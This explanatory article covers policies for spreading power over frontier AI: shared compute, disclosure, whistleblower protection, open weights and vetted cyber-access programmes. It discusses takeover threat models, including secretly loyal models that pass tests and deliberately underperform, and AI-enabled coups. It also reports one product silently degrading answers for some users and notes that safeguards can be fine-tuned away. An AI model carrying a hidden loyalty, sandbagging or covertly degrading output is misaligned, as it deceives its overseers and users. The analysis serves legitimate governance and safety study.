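# Policies for distributing power over AI: shared compute and capabilities, transparency and whistleblower protection

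## What power over AI consists of and why some want it spread

Policies for distributing power over AI aim to stop a few companies or officials from having sole control of the most capable AI systems. Some of these policies widen access to the systems and to the computing power behind them. Others require developers to disclose what their systems can do, or protect insiders who report danger or abuse. The main drawback of sharing is proliferation, the spread of a dangerous capability to more actors, some of whom may misuse it. For example, a model that finds flaws in software helps both the people who repair the software and those who attack it.

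The systems at issue are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. California's frontier AI law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, defines them more precisely as models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetical operations. Training produces the model weights, the numbers that determine how a model turns an input into an output. Whoever holds the weights can run and alter the model, so most leading developers keep theirs secret and sell access over the internet. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Running a trained model is called inference. Both training and inference need compute, meaning chips, data centres and electricity.

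### Four components of power over AI

Adapting a definition from the sociologist Max Weber, Stead and Hobbs define power in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* as an actor's ability to get the outcomes it favours even when others resist. They treat unequal access to models and unequal access to hardware as separate sources of power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, instead distinguishes information about AI, authority over its development and access to its capabilities, and recommends a different way of sharing each. Together, the two accounts give four components of power over AI: compute, use of the models, knowledge of what the models can do, and authority to decide what to train and release.

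Each component of power over AI is worth little without the rest, as a hypothetical case shows. Suppose a foreign developer sells a small country's cyber-defence agency access to a frontier model, and nothing more. The agency uses the model to look for security flaws in hospital networks. It can afford enough inference to examine three hospitals a week, while the developer could run thousands of copies at once. The developer also has a stronger model in internal deployment, meaning that its staff use the model inside the company before or without public release. The agency has never heard of that model, so it cannot prepare for attackers having something similar. It also has no say in whether the developer closes its account or releases the stronger model. Having many chips of its own would not solve these problems, because without a frontier model's weights the agency could run only whatever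 open-weight models were available. Full knowledge of the stronger model, by itself, would let the agency do little more than warn the hospitals.

Compute is the easiest of the four to measure, and a few companies control most of it. Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, according to Stead and Hobbs. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google together control over two-thirds of global AI compute. Counting competing models can therefore mislead, because several rivals may all depend on one cloud provider or chip supplier, as Marciniak (2026) points out in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*. Forethought raises a related problem with sharing models to equalise power. If the best results take a great deal of inference, two parties with the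 same model but very different amounts of compute remain unequal.

### The argument from coups

The most alarming danger that spreading control is meant to prevent is an AI-enabled coup, in which a small group illegitimately seizes state power and relies on AI in place of human supporters. Forethought argues that such seizures have so far needed soldiers to move, civil servants to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy running, and all of them can refuse. Even dictators depend on them. Established democracies rarely see coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Stead and Hobbs find the same dependence at the top, where heads of state have needed generals and intelligence chiefs who could turn against them, and company heads have needed boards and senior executives.

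This check has often failed. Military and other elites carried out more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and a few battalions have sometimes been enough when the rest of the army stayed out. But the plotters still had to persuade those battalions. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, the person who commands the systems would need to persuade far fewer people, perhaps none.

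Forethought names three risk factors. Leaders of institutions could acquire an AI workforce loyal to them personally, such as military robots that obey a president's illegal order. Developers could build secret loyalties into AI systems, which would still pass their tests. And one person or a small group could gain exclusive access to a powerful capability. Systems with either kind of loyalty threaten a state mainly once its army or administration uses them on a large scale. Exclusive access can be a threat without such deployment, and it is the risk that policies for sharing AI address most directly.

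Forethought expects exclusive access to arise in two ways. The first is that the number of developers shrinks. By April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led the rankings on GPQA Diamond, a demanding test of scientific knowledge. Frontier development has the cost structure of a natural monopoly, with enormous upfront costs and little extra cost for each new customer. A developer that automated its own research might pull away from its rivals, then use its lead to buy more chips, lobby for restrictions on competitors or sabotage them. A government might also merge the developers into one project for security. The second way is that developers, even if several remain, are likely to withhold their most dangerous capabilities and release the others months after their own staff have begun using them. A delay of some months matters little when progress is slow, but it could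 leave everyone else far behind if AI were speeding up AI research.

Access could also narrow inside a single company. At the time of the report, many employees could use versions of their company's models that had few safeguards, so many people knew what those models could do. As capabilities become more dangerous, security rules will probably exclude most of these employees. A chief executive could demand an exemption to stay productive, and a head of state could demand one for national security. Automation also narrows access, because engineers whom AI has replaced no longer have a reason to use the newest model. Those who still have access could hide how capable it is, or instruct a model secretly loyal to them to do badly on tests.

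Forethought says such a group could develop weapons without staff who might disclose the work, break into military systems, and produce political strategy or propaganda of a quality that no opponent could match. It roughly estimates that in 2030 one developer could run one billion to ten billion copies of a human-level system, each working about five times a person's hours, if AI by then matches the human brain in computing efficiency. In one of its scenarios, a government centralises AI development, and the president and a few officials keep the best hacking tools to themselves. When the legislature opposes him, the president uses the tools to take over the army's robots and imposes martial law.

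All this is a forecast, since no AI-enabled coup has taken place and Forethought says its risk factors depend on AI far more advanced than the systems of April 2025. Forethought reasons that if everyone had the same capabilities, different actors could keep one another in check. This holds only where defenders can match attackers who have equal tools, which is doubtful for weapons research. Forethought accepts this limit and wants strategic and general intellectual capabilities shared widely but military ones kept to a few overseers. It compares coup risk with proliferation risk in a matrix of who has access.

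A leader intent on seizing power could abolish the safeguards first. Forethought concedes this but replies that some measures benefit other powerful parties, who would resist losing them, and that many potential usurpers are opportunists who would act only if they saw an easy opening. The first reply seems stronger for measures that give outsiders something of their own, such as an auditor's access to a model, than for internal rules that a chief executive can rewrite.

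### Grounds that do not depend on coups

People who find the coup scenario far-fetched may still want control over AI to be spread more widely, partly for economic reasons. Von Thun (2026), in *AI agents could make Big Tech bigger*, worries about personal AI agents, programs that buy things, send emails and make bookings for their users. People can switch between chatbots fairly easily, but an agent that has learned a user's habits and is connected to their bank, calendar and email is much harder to leave. Google already bundles its agent with Search and Android, and Microsoft bundles its own with Office. Von Thun admits that competition is fierce at present but argues that it may not last. Colville (2026), in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*, also fears a monopoly or oligopoly, but welcomes the spread of agents beyond expert users. According to The Tribune's *AI's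 biggest risk lies in concentration of capital and power*, Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned in November 2026 that a few dominant AI companies could take a disproportionate share of the gains while smaller businesses and their workers lose opportunities.

Independent researchers without industrial quantities of compute can study small models, but they may be unable to reproduce or challenge a company's claims about its largest ones. Marciniak asks for enough public capacity to test such claims without depending on the firms under examination, though he does not conclude that scientists have a right to unlimited compute. Konwinski's July 2026 essay, *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, gives an example of that dependence. Anthropic had adopted a policy under which its product could silently give worse answers to users who appeared to be training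 competing systems. A scientist who measured the model through an affected account could have unknowingly published wrong results. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers objected.

For governments outside the United States, the issue is autonomy. In 2025, all the frontier developers that Forethought counted were American, so other countries' ministries, hospitals and companies were relying on decisions that foreign firms and a foreign government could change. Marciniak, writing about the European Union, sees the greatest danger to people's rights when a service is important, its provider is hard to replace, the provider's decisions are opaque, and nobody can get them reviewed. He does not consider a company's size wrong in itself.

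Another argument for spreading power over AI concerns consent. An unelected developer that decides who may work with frontier models is making a kind of public policy. Konwinski thinks many leaders of these companies are thoughtful and serious, but objects that good intentions are not a system of government. BolNews' *Bill Gates Warns of AI Power Concentration* summarises an interview with The Economist in which Gates called for public oversight instead of control by the owners of a few companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has also said that he worries about a few powerful players controlling AI, according to TechRadar's *The right approach is for people to deeply control the future*, published in August 2026.

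### The case for fewer developers

There is also a serious argument for concentrating power over AI, and some of its best statements come from people who end up rejecting it. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines what would happen if Western countries merged their efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. A single project would have fewer security systems for a thief to breach. It would also have more money to protect its weights, and probably help from the US government's security services. Merging would end the race between Western companies, which gives each a reason to cut its safety work short to avoid coming second.

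Forethought doubts that centralising AI development in one project would bring large gains. Teams inside one project can race each other, regulation could slow a race between several companies, and competition sometimes rewards the developer with the safer product. A single project would also be a more tempting target, and China might respond by centralising and speeding up its own work. Forethought considers the balance very unclear but guesses that centralising would do net harm, because it would concentrate power so heavily. A merged project could let many companies sell access to its models, but its leaders could reverse that policy, whereas competing developers sell access because they need the revenue.

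Forethought's discussion of racing only partly addresses one argument against this conclusion. Critics compare building an advanced AI to drawing a ball from an urn in which some of the balls are disastrous. More projects mean more draws, and one developer's safe system offers little protection against a dangerous one that another builds later. Governments could respond by regulating several developers at once, but the critics reply that a regulator strong enough to stop every dangerous project would itself be a form of centralised control. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether governments can restrain many developers without taking over their work, and nobody has yet shown that they can.

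### Three families of policy and one statute

Policies responding to these worries differ in which component of power they shift. Widening access can mean publishing a model's weights, building a public computing cluster, or setting up a trusted-access programme, which lets vetted users use models or functions that are closed to the public. These programmes often aim for differential access, which means giving defenders earlier or fuller use of a dangerous capability than likely attackers get.

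Disclosure rules spread knowledge about an AI model beyond its developer. They can cover the model's capabilities, how the developer uses it internally, and its model specification, the document that states how the developer intends the model to behave and whom it should obey.

Companies may leave out of their official disclosures what they would rather hide, and whistleblower protection is meant to fill that gap. A whistleblower is an insider who reports wrongdoing or danger to a manager, an authority or the public. The law or policy protects them from retaliation, including dismissal, demotion and the loss of company shares.

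SB 53 combined the three families of policy in one California statute. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have made developers liable for serious harm. He also commissioned an expert report, whose recommendations on transparency and whistleblowers shaped SB 53, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*. The March 2025 draft of SB 53 dealt only with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster called CalCompute. As amended in the Assembly on 5 September, it also required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. The Legislature's findings describe whistleblower protection as a means to transparency and transparency as an aid to competition. CalCompute is still a plan, because its section of the act takes effect only once the state funds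 it.

Other legislatures have taken up parts of the package. New York's frontier AI safety law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill introduced in May 2025, would protect AI workers who report dangers.

SB 53 addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as the risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage arising from weapons of mass destruction, crimes that an AI commits without human supervision, or an AI that escapes control. The act excludes the lawful activity of the federal government, and fear of a coup did not motivate it. It also leaves two of the four components of power over AI unchanged, since outsiders gain no right to use a frontier model and the developer still decides what to train and when to release it.

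## How widely to share a dangerous capability

Before outsiders get access to a frontier model, whether by law or by the developer's choice, someone has to decide which of its capabilities to share and with how many people. Forethought thinks developers can make most capabilities public at negligible risk. The difficult cases are capabilities such as designing weapons or breaking into computer networks, which could help a small group seize power but could also help a terrorist or a hostile state. Sharing such a capability more widely reduces the danger of a coup but increases the danger of misuse.

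### The risk matrix

Forethought's 2025 report on coups presents this trade-off as a matrix of who has access. A coup is most likely when a single actor holds the capability, and misuse is most likely when the whole public does. For dangerous capabilities, Forethought recommends an arrangement between these extremes, in which several trusted parties have access and monitor how the capability is used. It advises most strongly against leaving such a capability with a single actor.

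A developer could try to avoid both risks by banning all use of the capability, but Forethought considers a complete ban safe only if nobody can circumvent it, including the company's own executives. If the developer trained the model to refuse all requests of a certain kind, anyone who found a way around the refusals would have sole use of the capability. Insiders have the best chance of doing so, because technical staff often fine-tune models (train them further for a particular purpose), and fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards.

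### Different rules for different capabilities

Forethought wants more people to oversee military capabilities but few to use them. Private companies would need government supervision to research weapons that could enable a coup, and a government project would answer to both the executive and the legislature. Oversight would also cover factories, based on what they could make. For example, a plant that produces general-purpose drones would need oversight if its owner could quickly and discreetly switch to making armed ones.

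Forethought also wants to divide command of autonomous weapons. Each junior officer could control a small group of them, so that a general would still have to act through human subordinates. Alternatively, a large group of weapons could be set to act only on orders that several people have approved. Armies should buy from several suppliers in case one has built a secret loyalty into its weapons, but this works only if the suppliers use models from different developers.

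Hacking capabilities become less dangerous once defenders have used them to repair their own systems. Forethought therefore wants AI developers, armed forces and the bodies that oversee developers to get these capabilities first, followed by wider release. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, a programme for vetted users, also puts defenders first. Early users need monitoring because they could keep some of the flaws they find secret and exploit them later. Forethought wants several parties to review logs of this work, and wants good evidence that the hacking tools cannot compromise the monitoring.

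The worry with AI research is that an executive could order automated researchers to put a secret loyalty into the next model, using methods too advanced for anyone else to detect. Forethought proposes giving auditors, government institutes and employees from several teams research tools as powerful as the executive's. Banning the dangerous tasks outright would be difficult, because an auditor testing a detection method may need to train a model with a hidden loyalty, and an AI system asked to help may be unable to tell the test from a real attempt. Forethought suggests that developers either log such work for later review or require several people to approve it, with stricter checks on projects that use a lot of compute.

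Forethought would share strategic capabilities, which include forecasting, persuasion and political planning, most widely, since public use seems unlikely to be catastrophic. If public release would be too disruptive, Forethought would give legislators from all parties, auditors, company employees and foreign officials the same access as the head of state, though those with larger inference budgets would still get more from it. Forethought admits that nobody knows how far AI will surpass people at strategy.

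These rules are easiest to apply when a developer can separate one capability from another. But the same model may be able to plan an election campaign and find a flaw in a hospital's network. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can choose which requests to allow for each user, whereas publishing the weights releases all of the model's capabilities together.

### A worked illustration

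The matrix does not specify how many holders there should be, but a simple formula shows what the answer depends on. The numbers below are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones.

Suppose that n parties hold a dangerous capability. In each period, perhaps a year, each has a probability p of misusing it and a probability q of attempting to seize power with it. Each of the other holders has a probability b of blocking such an attempt, independently of the rest. A seizure succeeds only if all n − 1 of them fail to block it, so the expected number of harmful events per period is:

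np + nq(1 − b)^(n−1)

The first term is misuse, which grows in proportion to the number of holders. The second is successful seizures of power. Extra holders might attempt a seizure, but they might also stop someone else's attempt. The table gives results per 100 periods for p = 0.5% and q = 5%.

| Holders | Misuse | Seizures if b = 50% | Total if b = 50% | Seizures if b = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
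| 1 | 0.5 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 9.0 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.9 | 3.9 | 17.7 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.1 | 5.1 | 19.4 |

With b at 50%, adding a second holder makes things slightly worse. It doubles the number of attempts and halves their chance of success, so seizures stay the same while misuse doubles. Further holders reduce the total, which reaches its minimum of 3.9 at six holders. After that, seizures are so rare that each new holder mainly adds misuse.

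With b at 10%, sharing the capability among six holders increases successful seizures to 17.7, more than three times as many as with one holder. In general, adding a holder to a group of n reduces seizures only if b is greater than 1/(n + 1). At 10%, it would take 35 holders to bring seizures below the level for a single holder, and misuse would by then have risen to 17.5.

Sharing therefore helps only if the holders can stop one another and act independently. Suppose the six holders are agencies under one minister, so that when one attempts a seizure, the other five either all resist or all stand aside. With a 50% chance that they resist, there are 15 successful seizures per 100 periods, compared with 0.9 if the holders are independent. Blocking a seizure also takes more than access to the same model, because a holder has to learn of the attempt in time and have the authority and means to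 act.

The formula also treats a misuse and a seizure as equally bad. In this example, a single holder would be best if a misuse were twice as bad as a seizure, and ten holders would be best if a seizure were ten times as bad as a misuse. Two people who agree on every probability could therefore still disagree about how widely to share the capability, because they differ on whether a dictatorship or an epidemic would be worse.

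### When well-meaning holders disagree

Giving more people a dangerous capability can be dangerous even if none of them wants power or intends harm. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the example of scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV while working on a vaccine. Publishing the discovery could help people develop defences, or help someone build a weapon. Most of the group thinks publication is too risky, but one member disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference. The most optimistic member has in effect decided for everyone, which Bostrom and colleagues call the unilateralist's curse.

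In their model, N unselfish and unbiased people each estimate the value of an action to everyone, and each acts if the estimate is positive. An estimate equals the true value, V, plus a random error. If F(x) is the probability that the error is below x, one person will mistake a harmful action for a beneficial one with probability 1 − F(−V), and at least one of N people will with probability 1 − [F(−V)]^N. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and V is −1, one person wrongly acts about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person does is about 50% with four people and about 58% with five.

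One of the historical cases that Bostrom and colleagues describe resembles the dispute over AI. Until the late 1970s, perhaps only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each kept it secret. Staff at the magazine *The Progressive* believed that this secrecy left nuclear policy to a security elite without public scrutiny, so they worked out the mechanism and published it. They accepted that this might help other countries build the bomb. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to judge whether the staff were right.

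The unilateralist's curse applies most directly to a decision to publish model weights. If five developers have similarly dangerous models and four keep theirs closed, the fifth can still make the capability public. Publication is also irreversible, which makes the problem worse. The formula assumes that developers' errors are independent, but developers who read the same test results may all make the same mistake. Adding another developer would then increase the danger by less than the formula suggests.

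People in this position can try to correct for the curse in three ways. They can share their evidence, but they may still disagree, and sometimes sharing it is itself the dangerous act. They can also demand a larger expected benefit before acting, because one person's decision to act matters only if everyone else has held back, which suggests that she may be too optimistic. In one version of the model, two people should each act only if their estimate of the benefit exceeds 0.54, and four only if it exceeds 1. Finally, they can leave the decision to an agreed authority, which Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, summarise as "comply in action, defy in thought". They show that even letting the tallest person decide would remove the group's bias towards acting, though they prefer existing laws and institutions.

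Vetoes create the opposite problem, because if any one of several people can block an action, the most pessimistic of them decides and the group will do too little. Giving every overseer a veto over releasing a model would therefore keep some useful capabilities from the public. Overseers who can block a coup should not automatically be able to block ordinary use.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that lone dissenters have done a great deal of good. It notes that Bostrom and colleagues themselves doubt that their principle of conformity, which discourages acting alone, would have improved history on balance, and that they treat Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers as beneficial. The essay adds that funding, punishment and loyalty to friends already discourage people from acting alone. It makes an exception for areas such as weapons technology, but says the harms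 there are well known and altruists play at most a minor part. This reasoning fits AI less well, because developers who publish powerful models often say they are serving the public, and experts disagree about how much harm the models can do.

### One project or several

Whether the West should have one AGI project or several is also a question about how widely to share a dangerous capability, in this case among developers. Forethought's guess that merging the projects would do net harm depends on judgments about security, the race with China and the abuse of power.

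A thief needs only one copy of the weights, so several developers with similar models are only as secure as the least secure of them. This is probably the best argument for merging them into one project. Forethought replies that some weaknesses grow with the number of employees and buildings, so a large enough project could offer thieves more openings than several small ones. It also expects merging to help less against China, which would be among the most capable and motivated thieves, than against lesser ones. Forethought thinks the US government could secure several developers, or require them to secure themselves, but says it may be wrong about this.

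Merging American AI projects into one could give the United States a larger lead over China by pooling compute. A larger lead would leave more time to pause at the most dangerous stage, when AI is passing human ability. But the lead might not grow if China centralised too, or if the single project proved more bureaucratic and less inventive. If politicians had created the project to beat China, they might also find it hard to justify a pause.

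One advantage of having separate developers is that they can check one another. Developers with equally capable models can look for secret loyalties in each other's systems, and an army can use one company's AI to monitor another's. In the terms of the worked illustration, such developers have a reasonable chance of blocking a seizure of power. A single project far ahead of everyone else would have to inspect itself, perhaps with AI systems that shared the secret loyalty it was looking for. A charter could impose checks and balances, but Forethought had seen no convincing plan to stop such a project from ignoring them.

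Forethought's conclusion also depends on how it ranks the dangers. Its researchers put the risk of catastrophe from AI with unintended goals below 10%, which they say is lower than many others' estimates. Someone who thought that risk much higher and expected a merger to buy time for safety work could reasonably accept a greater concentration of power. Forethought has not modelled this trade-off, and it thinks the design of a project matters more than whether there is one project or several.

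Some designs combine central control with private competition. A central project could do only the initial training and safety tests, then share its models with private companies, which would adapt them and sell access. Alternatively, several developers could keep training their own models, but each would need a central body's approval to train a much more capable one. A government could also limit the leading developer's advantage by requiring it to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best model.

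Several governments could also run a joint project, and Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores this option. One proposal is modelled on Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, and treats AGI as commercial infrastructure instead of a weapon. Member governments might be more independent of one another than agencies under one president. Forethought describes most of the series as unfinished work that it does not currently plan to continue.

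### Open weights as the limiting case

Publishing a model's weights shares it as widely as possible, with anyone who has suitable hardware. Users can run the model privately, adapt it to their own needs and study how it works. They can also remove its guardrails, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes. When a developer sells access over the internet instead, it can keep logs, close accounts and add new safeguards when it discovers misuse. It can do none of this for copies of published weights that other people hold, and although it can release a safer version, it cannot make anyone delete the old one.

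Some open-weight models have weak safeguards even before anyone removes them. According to The Decoder, the British and American government institutes that test AI jointly examined Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The model helped develop exploits, which are ways to attack software through its flaws, and helped with offensive hacking operations.

How much damage a release can do depends partly on how far open models trail the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation, regularly measures this lag using an index that combines many tests, and collects the results in *Open-weight models*. In October 2025, it put the average lag at three months. In May 2026, it found that the lag had averaged four months since January, or 8 points on the index, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Open models were therefore not catching up on this overall measure.

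Leading open models are several months behind closed ones at hacking, though estimates of the gap vary. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a mid-2026 comparison by the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. In October 2026, Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months, using its own tests and a newer open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Because the two organisations use different tests, the later figure does not show that the gap has widened since.

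A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability, because the frontier moves quickly. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model at hacking when it came out, yet significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive tasks. AISI measures the lag from the release dates of closed models, so its figures understate the lead of a developer that has a stronger model in internal deployment.

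If these lags persist, keeping a hacking capability closed delays its spread by several months but does not prevent it. The delay could still be valuable if defenders use it to repair their systems. According to The Decoder, AISI warned that the shrinking gap leaves defenders less time and that open models are much cheaper to run.

### The case for openness and the replies

Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, argues for openness on the grounds that restricting AI models concentrates power in those who hold the weights. Howard compares a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen, because its manufacturer cannot prevent every misuse. A regulator who insists on safety must therefore keep the full model from the public and allow only a restricted service. The company's staff still have the full model, as does anyone who steals it through bribery or blackmail. Howard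 expects ambitious people to seek jobs in these companies or in the departments that regulate them. If AI becomes extremely powerful, Howard argues, this division could leave a few groups stronger than any state, and a board that licensed AI development might become the most powerful body in the world.

Howard would regulate harmful uses of models instead of their training, and protect the places where an attacker could do most damage. If someone could use a benchtop DNA printer to make a dangerous pathogen, the authorities should secure the printers. He admits this would be a big job, but considers it smaller and less intrusive than controlling the world's computers. He also expects wide access to strengthen defence, because most people are not malicious and many more experts could work on countermeasures.

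An essay from the policy institute Chatham House places more weight on markets and public services. It argues that governments should treat decentralising AI power as a goal in itself, comparable to antitrust policy. Creating a new model is prohibitively expensive, but adapting an existing one can cost much less, so open weights give smaller firms a way into the market. They also let researchers look for bias and security problems, and help people serve languages that large companies neglect. BLOOM, an open model that more than 1,000 researchers helped to build, works in 46 languages. The essay warns that licensing developers could favour the large companies calling for it.

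Most of these benefits are hard to dispute for models with no dangerous capabilities, and Forethought would also make most capabilities public. The essay's main examples, such as BLOOM and the image generator Stable Diffusion, date from 2022 and don't show what to do with a model that can write working exploits.

The honesty of most users is only partly reassuring for such a model. If a million people download it and one in 100,000 is malicious, ten malicious people have it. Howard prefers to punish harmful use, which works better against people the police can find and arrest than against a foreign criminal group. His point about theft is stronger, since closed developers may fail to protect their weights. But even imperfect security can delay attackers or keep out the less skilled ones.

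Open weights also spread power less completely than their supporters hope. The leading open models in the 2026 tests came from companies such as Z.ai and Moonshot AI, rather than from volunteers pooling their gaming computers, which Howard suggested in 2023 as a way to train large models. People who download the weights can keep using the current model indefinitely, but they still depend on these companies to train and publish the next one.

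Some evidence suggests that open models help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's AI agents breached its systems in July 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated because a hospital can't adapt as quickly as a ransomware gang, which can change its tactics in a week.

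An experiment that Epoch AI published in October 2026 supports his point about speed. Developers of open-source software such as the Firefox browser often publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update. An attacker can work out the flaw from the fix and target people who still have the old version. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Each attack needed only one click from the victim.

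## Developers' programmes for vetted users

A developer that keeps a hacking model from the public can still let selected defenders use it. Vetting is meant to lower the chance that any one holder misuses the capability (p in the earlier illustration), so that more people can safely hold it.

### Promote, manage or deny

In *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Ee and colleagues explain how developers could apply differential access to AI with advanced hacking skills. They complain that developers usually consider how criminals could misuse a capability but not which defenders could safely use it. Refusing everyone access is also risky, because a foreign intelligence service may build or steal a similar model while defenders have nothing to match it.

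Their recommendation depends first on how dangerous the capability is. If a model's skills are no better than those of widely available open models, they would promote access, by publishing the model or by offering defenders discounts and early use. For riskier skills they would manage access, giving vetted defenders fuller use than the public. For the most dangerous skills, such as those that could give a small criminal group the powers of a state's hackers, they would deny access by default and admit only a few selected defenders. To rate a model, they suggest a scale from AISI that runs from 0, for no skill, to 6, for the skill of a well-resourced state. A model's level is its highest score, so one that scores 2 at some tasks and 5 at others counts as a 5.

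The choice also depends on the defender. Ee and colleagues consider an organisation's criticality, meaning how much society relies on it, and its maturity, meaning how secure and technically able it is. Apple and Microsoft rank high on both. Independent security researchers are often technically able, but society relies on them less, and there are so many of them that a developer would struggle to supervise them. They would be among the first to lose access if a model became much more dangerous.

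A regional power company with a small IT department, no AI specialist and decades-old control equipment, for example, is highly critical but not mature. If a new model has only modest hacking skills, the developer can let the company use it like anyone else. That may achieve little, because the company has nobody to set the model up and regulators demand extensive documentation. Ee and colleagues would therefore also give early access to the firms that supply the company's security products. One of these firms could build a tool that lists every device on the company's network and flags the badly configured ones. Bad configuration played a part in all five infrastructure attacks that Ee and colleagues reviewed, and three of the five involved no major software flaw. In the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, the weakness was a remote-access system that did not require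 a second proof of identity.

If the model can write working exploits, the developer would manage access. In Ee and colleagues' example, large software and security companies get the model with few safeguards. Smaller suppliers of infrastructure security can use it to prove that a flaw is exploitable, but not to plan an attack on a particular target. The power company would probably get only the ordinary restricted model until it improved its own security, and would benefit mainly through its supplier.

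If the model is as capable as a well-funded state's hackers, the developer or a government would use it to stage a mock attack on the power company's network and report the weaknesses. Neither the company nor its supplier would use the model directly. The company would have to let outsiders into its most sensitive systems, and the service might cost more than the operators who need it most can afford.

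### How a vetted user gets in

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page current in December 2026, describes a three-tier scheme for vetting security professionals. Suppose the power company's security team wants to check whether flaws in its own software are exploitable, but Anthropic's model Claude keeps refusing to help. An administrator applies for the whole organisation, gives its legal name, address and registration number, and describes the team's work. The company must also confirm that its staff log in with a second proof of identity and that it replaces its access keys at least every seven days. A researcher applying alone needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic aims to reply within two days.

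Defense Access, the lowest tier, covers work such as analysing malware and responding to break-ins. By default, approval applies only to the company's own systems, and serving customers requires a separate approval.

Firms that look for weaknesses in systems by attacking them with the owner's permission need Red Team Access. Only organisations can apply, each for up to 75 users, and they must prove their competence and confirm that they run background checks. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation can instead show, among other things, that it has two certified testers and a recent client reference. Anthropic aims to review these applications in two weeks but was taking longer because of high demand. The top tier, Specialized Access, allows up to 25 users per organisation to test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, and Anthropic reviews each application with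 the US government. Anthropic forbids extortion, election interference and mass destruction of data in every tier.

Models refuse fewer requests from approved users. OpenAI illustrated the difference with a known flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. Its ordinary GPT-5.5 model refused to write an exploit and instead offered a program for detecting vulnerable versions. With trusted access, the model built a vulnerable test server and wrote the code to attack it. Anthropic relaxes only its safeguards on hacking for verified security teams, so its usual biology safeguards still apply to them.

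Anthropic normally requires verified users to let it keep records of their activity. It keeps data for 30 days by default for its Mythos models, which it considers its most capable at hacking, according to the product page *Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). Defenders have reason to object, since their requests can reveal customers' data and weaknesses in their own networks. Some customers with an existing exemption can use the programme internally without having their data kept. Ee and colleagues warn that developers might compete for customers by monitoring them less. Forethought wanted several parties to review such logs, but here the company that sells the service does most of the monitoring.

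Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. Anyone it turns down can reapply after seven days.

### Glasswing, Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

Anthropic began by choosing the users itself. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven partners that would use the model for defence, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. In June it added about 150 more, in over 15 countries (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It looked for organisations whose code could cause a catastrophe if attacked. For most members, it estimated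 that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. Users could apply by proving their identity, and the checks for individuals were automated. In April, OpenAI announced in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Users in the highest tiers could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model that refuses fewer requests and can look for flaws in a program without the source code. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying who uses them. Willison (2026) doubted that OpenAI's approach differed much from Anthropic's, since users who wanted the best tools still had to fill in an extra application form.

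In May OpenAI launched Daybreak, which offers defenders its cyber models and other security tools. It added two tiers in August. According to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*, Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as reviewing code and checking patches. Daybreak Red is for finding unknown flaws and testing exploits, and includes a new model, GPT-5.6-Cyber.

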